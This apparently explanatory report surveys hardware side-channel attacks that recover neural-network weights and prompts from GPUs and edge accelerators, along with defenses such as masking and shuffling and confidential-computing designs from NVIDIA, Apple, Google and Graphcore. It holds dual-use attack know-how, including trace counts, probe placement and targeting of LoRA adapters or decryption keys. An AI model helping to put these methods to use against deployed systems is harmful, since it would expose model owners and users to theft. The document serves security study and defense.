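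The target was EfficientNet, an image classifier with millions of weights. On the older Jetson Nano, recording the traces took ten days, and calculating each weight took another six minutes. The newer Orin Nano adds four products in one step, so an attacker must search the 4.3 billion combinations from the example above to recover weights in the model's deeper layers. Choosing inputs that make three of the four products zero would avoid this, but the researchers had not shown that it works for deeper layers, and they stopped after the first layer. The weights they recovered were random numbers rather than trained values.

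Most AI software now uses Tensor Cores, the parts of an NVIDIA GPU designed for multiplying matrices. They do so many multiplications at once that a single one is hard to pick out. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this parallelism. On the Orin Nano, a Tensor Core multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once, so the researchers predicted the combined power use of all 16 results instead of treating 15 of them as noise. They also combined several moments in each trace when the chip used the same weight. In one case, using three such moments reduced the number of traces needed to about 10,000.

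The researchers then tried the attack on a much larger consumer GPU, the GeForce RTX 4090, running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They used an antenna up to a metre away, because placing a probe close to the chip would have required removing the heat sink, which can easily damage such a card. To find one weight, they had to assume that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights. They call the result a proof of concept that is not yet practical.

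| Attack and chip | Position of probe or antenna | Traces | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA, Jetson Nano | Beside the chip | Up to 20 million | 9,564 weights and biases from two layers |
| BarraCUDA, Jetson Orin Nano | Beside the chip | Up to 3 million | 316 weights from one layer |
| Kraken, Jetson Orin Nano | On or near the chip's surface | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | All 288 weights of one layer, with chosen inputs |
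| Kraken, RTX 4090 | One metre away, through glass | 2 million | One weight; the correct values of two others ranked fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates |

Chosen inputs, which made the Orin Nano attack feasible, don't work on a language model. The model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication, so an attacker can't write a prompt that sets selected numbers to zero. Horvath and colleagues estimate that attacking a weight without knowing its neighbours would require testing up to 2^44 (about 18 trillion) combinations. They add that the attacker might need a laser to hold part of the calculation constant.

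Users' data may be easier to steal than the weights. The antenna beside the RTX 4090 clearly showed how many tokens the model generated, because each one requires another pass through the model. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes extracting the output tokens themselves, as well as users' prompts, from language models on small devices.

### From hundreds of weights to billions

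At BarraCUDA's rate of six minutes per weight, one machine would need more than 11 years to extract a million weights and over 11,000 years to extract a billion. But many machines can share the work, and Horvath and colleagues thought a well-funded company or state could extract a whole image classifier. They also expected deeper layers to need no more traces than the first ones.

Qaiss and colleagues tested that expectation in a simulation and found it wrong. They gave the attacker noise-free traces that contained the exact number of changed bits. Fewer than ten such traces are enough to recover an AES key, but making a copy of a neural network about as accurate as the original took far more.

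| Network | Layers | Noise-free traces needed for a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The number of traces needed grew exponentially with the number of layers, quadrupling from 8 layers to 11, while the total number of weights made little difference. BarraCUDA recorded about two million traces a day. If the number needed kept quadrupling every three layers, a 50-layer network would need more than a trillion, though two points are a weak basis for a forecast.

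One reason is that a network discards information as it processes an input. A classifier that recognises cats ignores most of what distinguishes one photo of a cat from another, so its deeper layers process less varied numbers, which give the attacker less to compare. This is why real photos worked better than random inputs.

Rounding also hides small differences between candidates. If a chip keeps only three digits, two candidates that give 812 + 0.34 and 812 + 0.35 both produce 812. In the small classifier, the correct weight and its nearest neighbour gave the same product for about a quarter of the inputs, even before the chip added it to the running total. Even with 150,000 perfect traces, the attacker couldn't recover every weight exactly. Each wrong guess also distorts the running totals that later guesses depend on.

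Real traces contain noise, and in the simulation even a little noise raised the number of traces needed by up to a hundredfold. At realistic noise levels, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million traces. Stealing a whole frontier model this way therefore seems out of reach for now. Mohammadi and colleagues credit an attack called NNLeak with extracting full models from AI accelerators, but Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a trained model of realistic depth from a small device. Both claims could be true if the models NNLeak extracted were small.

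The simulation covers only correlation attacks that work through the weights one by one. Qaiss and colleagues mention a newer method that uses emissions only to tell whether individual neurons are active and then calculates the weights. An attacker may also need to extract only a small part of the model. Many developers adapt an open model with LoRA, a method that stores the changes to each large table of weights as two narrow tables, and the attacker can download the original weights. For a table of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, a LoRA update of width 8 has 32,768 numbers instead of 4.2 million. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues present such adapted models as the realistic target.

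### Why encryption and isolation don't stop the leak

A chip's power use and radio emissions leak information about a model while the chip calculates with decrypted weights, so encrypting the stored weights doesn't prevent the leak. This is true even of the STM32N6, whose NPU decrypts the weights internally. A trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't prevent it either, because an attacker with a probe doesn't need to run software on the chip. One attack in the TPUXtract survey recovered the architecture and the first two layers' weights from an AMD accelerator, even though AMD encrypts that accelerator's circuit design.

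The decryption key may be a better target than the weights. An AES-128 key has 16 bytes, so guessing it one byte at a time takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, however large the model is. If the chip's cipher hardware leaks, an attacker could recover the key, copy the encrypted file from flash and decrypt every weight exactly. ST's leak-resistant cipher mode on the STM32H7S addresses this attack but doesn't protect the calculations after decryption.

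### Masking, shuffling and noise

Masking keeps power use from revealing a weight by splitting the weight into two random parts. Suppose the weight is 42, the input is 3 and the chip keeps only the last two digits of any result. In one run, the chip might split 42 into 77 and 65, which add up to 142 and so give 42. It multiplies each part by 3 to get 31 and 95, which add up to 126 and so give 26, the same result as 42 × 3. In the next run, it might use 24 and 18. Each part on its own is a random number, so the power used to process it doesn't depend on the weight.

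An attacker can still combine the leaks from both parts, but this usually takes many more traces. Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications. Non-linear steps require more work, because the chip can't determine from either part alone whether the original number is negative. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) point out in *No TPU Left Behind* that masking a network effectively requires custom circuits, so developers can't add it to an accelerator they have already bought.

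Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications in every run. If a weight's multiplication can happen at any of ten moments, the correlation at each moment falls to about a tenth of what it was. The number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so the attacker needs about 100 times as many, or about ten times as many if they add together the measurements from all ten moments. A hundredfold increase would raise the 300,000 traces that BarraCUDA typically needed on the Orin Nano to 30 million, which would take about ten days to record. By the same rule, doubling the noise quadruples the number of traces needed.

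Horvath and colleagues recommend shuffling and masking in both of their papers. But Kurian and colleagues argue that existing shuffling methods assume a chip that calculates one step at a time, which GPUs and TPUs don't do. Their alternative for the Edge TPU works on unmodified chips. The developer trains several compatible versions of every layer, and the device picks one version of each layer at random for every run. Three versions of each of ten layers give 59,049 possible combinations.

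The Edge TPU can't skip the unused versions of a convolutional layer (the main kind in image models), so it calculates all of them and multiplies the unwanted results by zero. Model size and running time therefore grow in proportion to the number of versions, while accuracy changed by less than 1 percent. Kurian and colleagues checked for leaks with a standard statistical test that compares traces from a fixed input with traces from random ones. In a configuration with very different versions, most of the network passed. The test found no leak there in the recorded traces, but an attacker who records more might still find one.

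Using random versions of the weights doesn't hide a model's architecture, because every version of a layer has the same shape. Kurian and colleagues suggest defending against the TPUXtract attack by inserting dummy operations between layers or running unrelated work at the same time. Both defenses use computing time.

A metal enclosure would block a distant antenna without slowing the chip, but an attacker who owns the device can open the enclosure. When Horvath and colleagues reported BarraCUDA to NVIDIA, the company acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. A data centre can follow that advice, but the maker of a camera or robot can't control access to devices it has sold.

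## How does an NVIDIA GPU shut out the owner of the server?

The company that runs a data centre has access to its GPUs at any time. NVIDIA therefore offers confidential computing, a mode introduced with its Hopper generation of data-centre GPUs, which includes the H100. In this mode, the operator can still assign GPUs to customers and switch the server off, but should not be able to read or alter a customer's model, prompts or answers.

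The GPU can only provide this protection together with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps the host out. The customer's software runs in this virtual machine and controls the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also gets the data on the GPU.

### Attackers in and out of scope

NVIDIA assumes that the attacker already controls the host. According to Gu and colleagues, this attacker can replace the server's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, record and change traffic on the PCIe link, install other firmware on the GPU, or move the GPU from one virtual machine to another. This description includes attackers A and B, and an attacker C who taps the PCIe link.

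NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) sets a wider goal of preventing interposers from leaking data from the PCIe link or the server's DDR memory. The GPU can protect only the link. The DDR memory depends on the processor's encryption, and Intel considers interposer attacks on that memory out of scope.

NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks and attacks that only stop the service. An attacker D who opens the chip's package to probe the GPU's memory is therefore out of scope. Gu and colleagues note that the dense layers of a modern GPU package make such probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

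The operator could also try to reach the GPU through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer in most servers that lets technicians control the machine remotely, even when its main operating system is down. In confidential mode, the GPU gives this controller only basic information about the GPU's health. The GPU also disables its debug port and its performance counters, because the counters could reveal what the chip is doing. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), developers can turn the counters back on in a special mode, but the GPU then fails attestation, so an operator can't use that mode without the customer noticing.

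### The parts on the GPU

Gu and colleagues identified four kinds of engine on the H100 that share the security work, and one region of memory that they protect.

| Part | Job in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts early and checks NVIDIA's signature on the GSP's firmware |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU, agrees on keys with the driver and carries out the driver's commands |
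| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks signed commands and wipes memory; can decrypt data but not encrypt it |
| Copy engines | Decrypt data on its way into protected memory and encrypt it on its way out |
| Compute protected region | Holds the model and the user's data; may take up 90 percent of the GPU's memory |

Public sources differ on which engine sets up the protected region and writes the attestation report. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 does both, but NVIDIA engineers said in a talk that the FSP does. The discrepancy doesn't matter for security, because customers have to trust both engines.

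Once one of the GPU's compute units has accessed the protected region, the hardware blocks that unit from all other memory. A faulty or malicious program on the GPU therefore can't copy plaintext weights anywhere the host could read them. Data has to leave through an engine that encrypts it.

### The path of a model and a prompt

A GPU normally reads its input straight from the server's memory. It can't do that here, because the processor keeps every device out of the virtual machine's private memory. The data instead goes through what NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the operator can all read.

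1. Once the GPU has passed attestation, the virtual machine decrypts the model file into its private memory.
2. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, encrypts a piece of the model with a key that it shares with a copy engine, and writes the result to the staging buffer.
3. The copy engine fetches the piece over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it and stores it in the protected region. The driver and the copy engine repeat this until they have moved the whole model.
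4. A user's prompt arrives over the internet. The virtual machine decrypts it, and the driver sends it to the GPU in the same way as the model.
5. The compute units calculate on the plaintext weights and prompt inside the protected region.
6. A copy engine encrypts the resulting tokens with a different key and writes them to the staging buffer. The driver decrypts them in private memory, and the virtual machine encrypts the answer again for the user.
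7. Before the GPU goes to another customer, a reset deletes the keys and wipes its memory.

NVIDIA keeps the source code for some of these steps secret, so Gu and colleagues had to infer how the driver handles weights and prompts. Asad and Grunseid later found good evidence for the encryption on a B200, a newer GPU from the Blackwell generation. While copying 8.25 gibibytes (GiB) of data from the GPU to the virtual machine, they recorded 17,505 calls to the decryption function. These calls processed 8.44 GiB in total, enough to account for all the copied data.

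### Forty-four keys and their counters

When the driver starts, it agrees on a master secret with the GSP through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side sends the other a number derived from a private one, and both then calculate the same secret without sending it over the link. They derive 44 session keys from this secret.

| Engine | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies, with one key for each direction | 2 |
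| GSP | The driver's memory transfers, with one key for each direction | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults, with one key for each of two kinds | 2 |
| SEC2 | Work from user programs and from system drivers, each with an encryption key and a signing key | 4 |
| SEC2 | Memory wiping, with an encryption key and a signing key | 2 |
| Copy engines | Data on eight engines, each with two keys for user programs and two for system drivers | 32 |
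| Total | | 44 |

With separate keys, someone who obtains the key for one direction of one copy engine can't decrypt the traffic on the others.

The copy engines use AES-GCM, which needs a different number for every message under the same key, because repeating a number would reuse the keystream. The driver and the GPU therefore keep a counter for each direction of each channel, and both increase it after every message.

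These counters also stop replay, because the receiver decrypts with its own count and ignores any number that comes with the message. Suppose a channel has carried six messages, so both sides expect number 7. If an attacker resends a recorded copy of message 4, the copy engine tries to decrypt it as message 7, finds that the tag doesn't match and rejects it. If the attacker deletes message 7 instead, message 8 fails for the same reason.

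Ensuring freshness is easy on a link like this because messages arrive in order, so one counter per direction is enough. It is harder for memory, where a program can read any block at any time and each block needs its own version number.

A counter must not restart from zero under the same key. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically, but according to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, this did not yet work on Blackwell GPUs or groups of eight Hopper GPUs. In such a group, the application crashes when the counter runs out of numbers, which is safer than repeating one, and the customer has to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. The numbers are 96 bits long. A plain 96-bit counter would never run out in practice, so some of the bits presumably serve another purpose.

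### Why the data in GPU memory is plaintext

The weights and prompts are stored as plaintext in the GPU's memory because NVIDIA protects that memory with access control alone. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) attributes this choice to the threat model. The H100's high-bandwidth memory is in the same package as the GPU's processor. An attacker would have to open the package to tap the wires between them, and NVIDIA considers this impractical. Processors encrypt ordinary server memory because it sits in a socket, where an attacker can insert an interposer.

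Another NVIDIA product, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, supports this explanation. Its memory chips are separate from the GPU's package, and NVIDIA's release notes say the card does encrypt the traffic to them. The notes don't mention integrity or freshness checks.

Speed also matters, and it is the reason Jain and colleagues gave. According to VentureBeat, a Blackwell GPU's memory moves about 8 terabytes a second. That is roughly 800 times the rate at which Asad and Grunseid could send encrypted data over PCIe, so the GPU would need far more encryption hardware to encrypt its memory at that speed.

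The GPU's memory holds data in plaintext, so it must be wiped when an operator moves the GPU from one virtual machine to another. Otherwise, the next customer could find the previous customer's weights, prompts or session keys.

### How much the firewall hides

A host normally controls a GPU through address windows. One leads to the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status, and another to its memory. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host's access to the protected region of memory and hides most of the registers. It leaves a few visible because the operator still has to manage the card.

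Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 with a program that read the entire 16-megabyte register window, four bytes at a time. This took about 4.2 million reads in each mode.

| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Any other value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |

The 99.78 percent figure somewhat overstates the firewall's effect, because most of those addresses gave only an error code even in normal mode. The number of fields that returned a value is a better measure, and it still fell from about 333,000 to 1,042.

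NVIDIA has not explained what the remaining 1,042 fields contain or why the host needs them, and Gu and colleagues call on it to do so. The scan tested only reading, so it does not show which settings the host can still change.

### What the operator can still see and change

Gu and colleagues also examined six routes that carry data between the virtual machine and the GPU. They found information leaks on five, but none of the leaks exposed a model's weights or a user's prompts. The sixth route, which carries the weights and prompts, depends on closed software that they could observe only from outside.

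| Route | What the operator can see or change |
|---|---|
| The driver's commands to the GSP | Positions in the queue, sequence numbers and the number of entries per command |
| The driver's memory transfers | Time taken, which separates large transfers from small ones |
| Memory fault reports | A pointer that moves whenever a fault occurs |
| Unified memory, which moves data automatically between processor and GPU | Part of SEC2's command queue and its completion signals |
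| Memory wiping | The wiping commands, which have a signature but no encryption, and the completion signals |
| User programs, including their data | Unknown |

The leak on the command route is the most informative. The driver places its commands in a queue in shared memory. It encrypts each command but not the header or the pointers that show which entry comes next. Some commands fill several entries, and Gu and colleagues found that the number of entries could reveal the type of command with high accuracy.

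An attacker who controls the host can also change the pointers. Gu and colleagues warn that this might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, but they don't report a working attack. If this route uses counters as the copy engines do, a command that arrives out of order should fail its check. The attacker might then be able to cause only a crash, which an operator can do anyway.

The timing leak is less useful to an attacker. Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The driver uses these transfers to manage the GPU, so an attacker could probably learn little about a customer's data from their size. The researchers recommend making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

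The unprotected completion signals, called semaphores, are numbers in shared memory that the GPU changes when it finishes a task. SEC2 can't encrypt data, so its semaphores are in plaintext and the host can overwrite them. An attacker could signal that the GPU has finished wiping some memory when it hasn't, and the driver might then give the unwiped memory to another program. The reset between customers should confine the damage to programs within the same virtual machine.

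For unified memory, an attacker could try to redirect SEC2 to a different list of commands, but SEC2 should reject forged commands because it checks the signature on each one before running it.

Gu and colleagues reported all of this to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper does not include a reply. Newer versions of NVIDIA's driver create an encryption key for memory wiping but don't yet use it, so NVIDIA may be planning to close at least one of the gaps. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that every request entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, but the plaintext headers and wiping commands are exceptions. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that the system protects bulk data but not always the context around it.

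### Protecting several GPUs at once

Large models don't fit on a single GPU, so operators connect several through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. The first Hopper software allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them.

Protected PCIe encrypts the traffic between processor and GPU but leaves NVLink traffic as plaintext to save time. No other customer can use the NVLink connections while one virtual machine has all eight GPUs, so the main remaining danger is that someone could physically tap them and read the intermediate results that the GPUs exchange.

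**Blackwell** closes this gap by encrypting NVLink as well. In August 2025 NVIDIA's software still supported only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine, but by mid-2026 it supported up to eight.

Blackwell can also work without the staging buffer if the rest of the server supports it. This direct method combines two industry standards, IDE, which encrypts the PCIe link in hardware, and TDISP, which lets a virtual machine check a device before giving it access to the virtual machine's private memory. The driver no longer has to encrypt each piece of data in software and copy it to shared memory, so there are fewer places where a mistake could leave something unprotected, as happened with the command headers.

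The direct method requires more trust in the GPU. A GPU that uses a staging buffer receives only what the driver sends it, but one with direct access could expose the virtual machine's private memory if its firmware has a vulnerability. Intel's version therefore requires the customer to include the GPU in the virtual machine's trusted computing base.

The processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them all have to support the direct method, and adoption has been slow. Linux received initial support in February 2026, according to Gu and colleagues, but NVIDIA's driver at that time still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. The direct method was still unavailable in August 2026 on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested.

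**Vera Rubin** extends the protection from one server to a whole rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that NVIDIA announced the feature at the CES trade show, with systems due in the second half of the year. NVIDIA describes a single security domain that includes 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the links between them. Vera is NVIDIA's own processor, so a customer no longer has to trust Intel or AMD but depends on NVIDIA for almost everything.

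NVIDIA also offers "confidential bare metal", which lets an AI company run its model on a dedicated machine without a virtual machine while still shutting out the owner of the building and hardware. This would suit companies that want to place their models in other firms' data centres. DataCenterNews reports that Google Cloud already runs a first Vera Rubin system for the London startup Ineffable Intelligence, but does not mention whether the system uses the confidential mode. No outside study comparable to that of Gu and colleagues seems to exist for Rubin yet.

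### What the protection costs

NVIDIA advertises confidential computing at up to 98 percent of normal speed. For a long time, outsiders had little data to compare this with. When Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in secure enclaves, prepared its own measurements of Blackwell GPUs in June 2026, it found no public ones.

The figure comes from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, which reports tests of one large language model on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs. NVIDIA tested 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Confidential mode reduced throughput (tokens generated per second) by 1.0 to 7.5 percent. Only two combinations reached 98 percent of normal speed, and the average was about 96 percent.

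Asad and Grunseid tested a wider range of work on a server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each task with and without protection on the same machine.

| Work on B200 GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| One GPU, 8-billion-weight model, standard software | 34 to 39% lower throughput |
| One GPU, 72-billion-weight model, improved software | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% in the worst |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-weight model, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% lower throughput |
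| Eight GPUs, same model and answers | About 3% lower throughput |
| Eight GPUs, same model, answers of 256 tokens | 14% lower throughput |
| Eight GPUs, same model, prompts of 32,768 tokens | No measurable loss |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | Steps take 11 to 13% longer |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | Steps take 24% longer |

NVIDIA's figure is therefore realistic for a well-configured service with fairly long answers, but not for every customer.

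The calculations hardly slow down. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, at 99.8 percent of normal speed. The slowdown occurs when commands or data enter or leave the GPU.

Starting a task on the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. The extra 12 microseconds or so add up because a language model needs many tasks for every token. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates the work for one token with 181 tasks. Protection made this work take 2.41 times as long when the processor started each task separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded all of them beforehand as a "CUDA graph" and started them with one command. At 12 microseconds each, the 181 tasks account for only about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds that protection added when the processor started tasks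 separately, so the actual delay per command may be longer. On a server with eight protected GPUs, the researchers measured about 31 microseconds per command.

Standard software normally copies each finished token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. This caused most of the 34 to 39 percent loss in the first row of the table. The improved software moves the copying to a separate thread. Asad and Grunseid report that this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the speed without protection. The first two rows of the table don't by themselves prove that the new software made the difference, because they are for different models.

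**Traffic between GPUs.** Encryption reduced the NVLink bandwidth for direct copies by 11 to 18 percent, and very small transfers took about four times as long. Better software can't remove this overhead, but an operator can reduce the traffic. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process a prompt and much less while they generate the answer, so encryption slows requests with short answers the most. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and still delivered 94 percent of the throughput.

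Protection slows training more than it slows running a finished model, because GPUs constantly exchange data during training. In this test, training with 16-bit numbers took 13.95 seconds per step without protection, slightly less than the 14.5 seconds with 8-bit numbers, which developers often use to save time. Protection widened the gap, raising the times to 15.8 and 18.0 seconds.

Loading a model also takes longer. In one test, data moved from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second with protection and 51.6 without. At those rates, a 70-gigabyte model would take 20 seconds to load instead of 1.4. The delay matters little for a service that runs the same model for weeks, but more for one that often switches between models.

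The loss is probably larger on older GPUs. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two language models on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Throughput fell by 15 and 17 percent relative to normal speed, the baseline used in the other studies. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it calculates them relative to the slower, protected speed. The first token also took 22 and 28 percent longer to arrive. The researchers did not look for the cause, so part of the loss may come from the software rather than the H100. They suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity for similar systems.

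It is still unclear how much confidential mode slows down models that run across several servers. Network cards can normally read a GPU's memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the processor and the staging buffer at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown, but they expect the direct encrypted method to solve the problem once both the GPU and the network card support it.

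## How do other makers protect work on AI servers?

NVIDIA's GPUs depend on a protected virtual machine on the server's processor, so a customer has to check both chips. Apple, Google, Graphcore and AMD each define the protected area differently. To compare them, it helps to ask whether the accelerator is inside the protected area, whether it encrypts its memory, whom the user has to trust, and whether outsiders can inspect the software.

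### Apple: a whole server as the enclave

Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers built around the company's own chips, which combine processor and accelerator. PCC protects the whole server rather than a virtual machine on it. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor also found in iPhones, protects the decryption keys and loads the list of programs that Apple has approved for that particular server, which are the only ones that can run on it.

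Apple left out remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging, so its own technicians see only a fixed set of measurements. The software deletes a user's data after each answer. At every restart, the Secure Enclave also generates a new random key for the server's storage and never saves it, so anything left there is unreadable after the next restart.

A request reaches the server in four steps:

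1. The phone contacts PCC through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address. A single-use token shows that the phone may use the service without identifying it.
2. Apple's load balancer, which distributes the work, offers the phone a small group of servers.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its attested software with a public list. It encrypts the request only for servers that pass.
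4. One of these servers decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.

Apple's threat model includes a highly skilled attacker with physical access who might extract data from a running server. This attacker is close to attacker D, whom NVIDIA and Caliptra leave out of scope. Apple tries to make such an attack hard to aim at a particular user, but doesn't claim that its chips would always withstand it.

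Suppose PCC had 1,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for 10 of them. An attacker who had broken into one server could decrypt about 1 percent of requests, but could not choose whose. The attacker would also have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to use a particular person's internet address to steer their requests to that server. This design protects a journalist or politician better than it protects users in general, since 1 percent of requests to a large service still come from many people. It doesn't protect a model's weights, because every server that runs the model holds the same ones.

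Apple also tries to keep tampered hardware out. It takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacture, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again at the data centre, with an outside observer present, before Apple issues the server a certificate. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers the controls over this provisioning system.

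Outsiders can inspect much of Apple's server software. Apple records the measurements of every production release in a public log and can't remove an entry unnoticed. Phones reject servers whose software isn't in the log. Apple also publishes the software images, including the Secure Enclave's unencrypted firmware, and tools for running a simulated server on a Mac. Most of this is compiled code, and Apple provides source code only for some security-critical parts. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the image, so a malicious release could run for weeks before researchers could examine it, although the evidence would remain in the log.

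Apple's overview explains how the server encrypts its storage but does not specify any encryption of its working memory.

### Apple's service on other companies' chips

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC beyond its own data centres, announcing in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that new Apple Intelligence features would run on Google Cloud. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), the servers combine NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, Intel processors with TDX (Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines) and Google's Titan chip as the root of trust. NVIDIA says its GPUs are already in use for the service.

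Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, said that the core requirements for Private Cloud Compute "remain exactly the same" on Google's cloud, as quoted in Apple Must's *Apple confirms Private Cloud Compute now works on Google's cloud*. But users now have to trust more companies. Apple designs the chip, writes the software and runs the building for its own servers, while users on Google Cloud also depend on NVIDIA's and Intel's chips, and on Google for the root of trust and physical security. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Apple and Google built the serving platform together.

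Physical protection may also be weaker. Intel considers interposer attacks on its processors' memory outside the scope of its protections, and Blackwell GPUs with high-bandwidth memory store weights and prompts in it unencrypted. Making attacks hard to target is therefore probably more important on these servers than on Apple's own.

### Google: TPUs behind a ring of enclaves

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on TPUs for tasks that involve private material on a user's phone, such as messages and photos. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes two kinds of protected server.

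A request first goes to confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, which choose a TPU to process it. Other confidential virtual machines check the answer against Google's policies before it goes back to the phone. The model runs on what Google calls a "hardened TPU platform". Every server has to pass attestation before the others will send it data, and the servers encrypt the traffic between them.

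Google rates the privacy and security of its TPU platform as comparable to those of a conventional enclave, though the platform is not one. Titan anchors the platform's attestation, only approved software can run on it, and administrators can't log in to enter commands. Google extended its hardware security architecture to TPUs with the sixth generation, Trillium. Google says it encrypts memory to protect the system against physical theft of data, but specifies this only for the virtual machines on AMD processors. It is unclear whether the TPUs encrypt their own memory.

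Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report on 100 person-days of work by ten consultants. They explain how a phone decides to trust a server:

- The phone's software contains a public key that belongs to the service.
- Keystore, Google's internal key service, holds the matching private key. It decrypts only for a server that presents a valid authorisation token.
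- Borg Prime, the program that manages all jobs on Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation report.

The phone therefore relies on Google's own check of the hardware. A rogue administrator should not be able to defeat this check, because separate procedures guard each component. Google as a whole could defeat it by making Borg Prime issue a token to a modified server that copies users' data. Only the relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly would then offer some protection, because they hide internet addresses and make it hard to single out one user.

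Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable, since a chip's designer could always build in a way to leak data. In theory, several independent companies could each compute on scrambled data that only all or most of them together could reveal, but this is still far too slow for AI models. Users must therefore trust the chip's designer, but it doesn't follow that they must also trust the same company to check the attestation. Apple's phones compare a server's software with a public log, which makes it harder for even Apple to change that software secretly.

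The consultants reported 11 findings, none above medium risk. The most important one for privacy concerns timing. A phone must get an anonymous token from one Google server before it sends a request to another. If only one person is using the service at that moment, someone who sees both events can link the person to the request. Google replied that the large number of simultaneous users hides such links. The consultants agreed that this makes the attack difficult, but noted that a single insider might attempt it and would probably go unnoticed.

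The review covered the hardware in less depth. It left out AMD's confidential computing platform. It included the TPU platform in its study of the overall architecture, but the detailed reviews that followed looked at network protocols, server software and access rules. The consultants also had to rely on Google for some evidence. For example, to confirm that a crash would not save users' data, they watched on a shared screen while Google crashed three programs.

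Google publishes hashes of the programs that run on its servers. Outsiders can use these to tell that a program has changed, but not what it does. At the time of the review, auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to check more. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the software.

### Graphcore: encryption on the accelerator

Apple and Google both protect a processor along with the accelerator. An older design from Microsoft and the British chip company Graphcore shows that an accelerator can protect its work without relying on a trusted processor. In *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) added security hardware to Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), a chip manufactured in 2020. They call the result the first AI accelerator to support confidential computing.

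An IPU doesn't need a trusted driver on the host as NVIDIA's GPUs do, because the compiler fixes every calculation and data transfer in advance. The host only has to deliver encrypted files, and it can't change the program without failing a check. Training a model works like this:

1. The model's developer compiles the program on a trusted computer and encrypts it. The owners of the training data encrypt their data under their own keys.
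2. They upload everything to the untrusted server, and the IPU switches to a protected mode that shuts out the host and wipes the chip's memory.
3. A separate root-of-trust chip on the board sends each party an attestation report. If satisfied, the parties send it their keys in encrypted form.
4. Cipher engines on the IPU decrypt the program and data as they arrive over PCIe, and encrypt the trained model on its way out.

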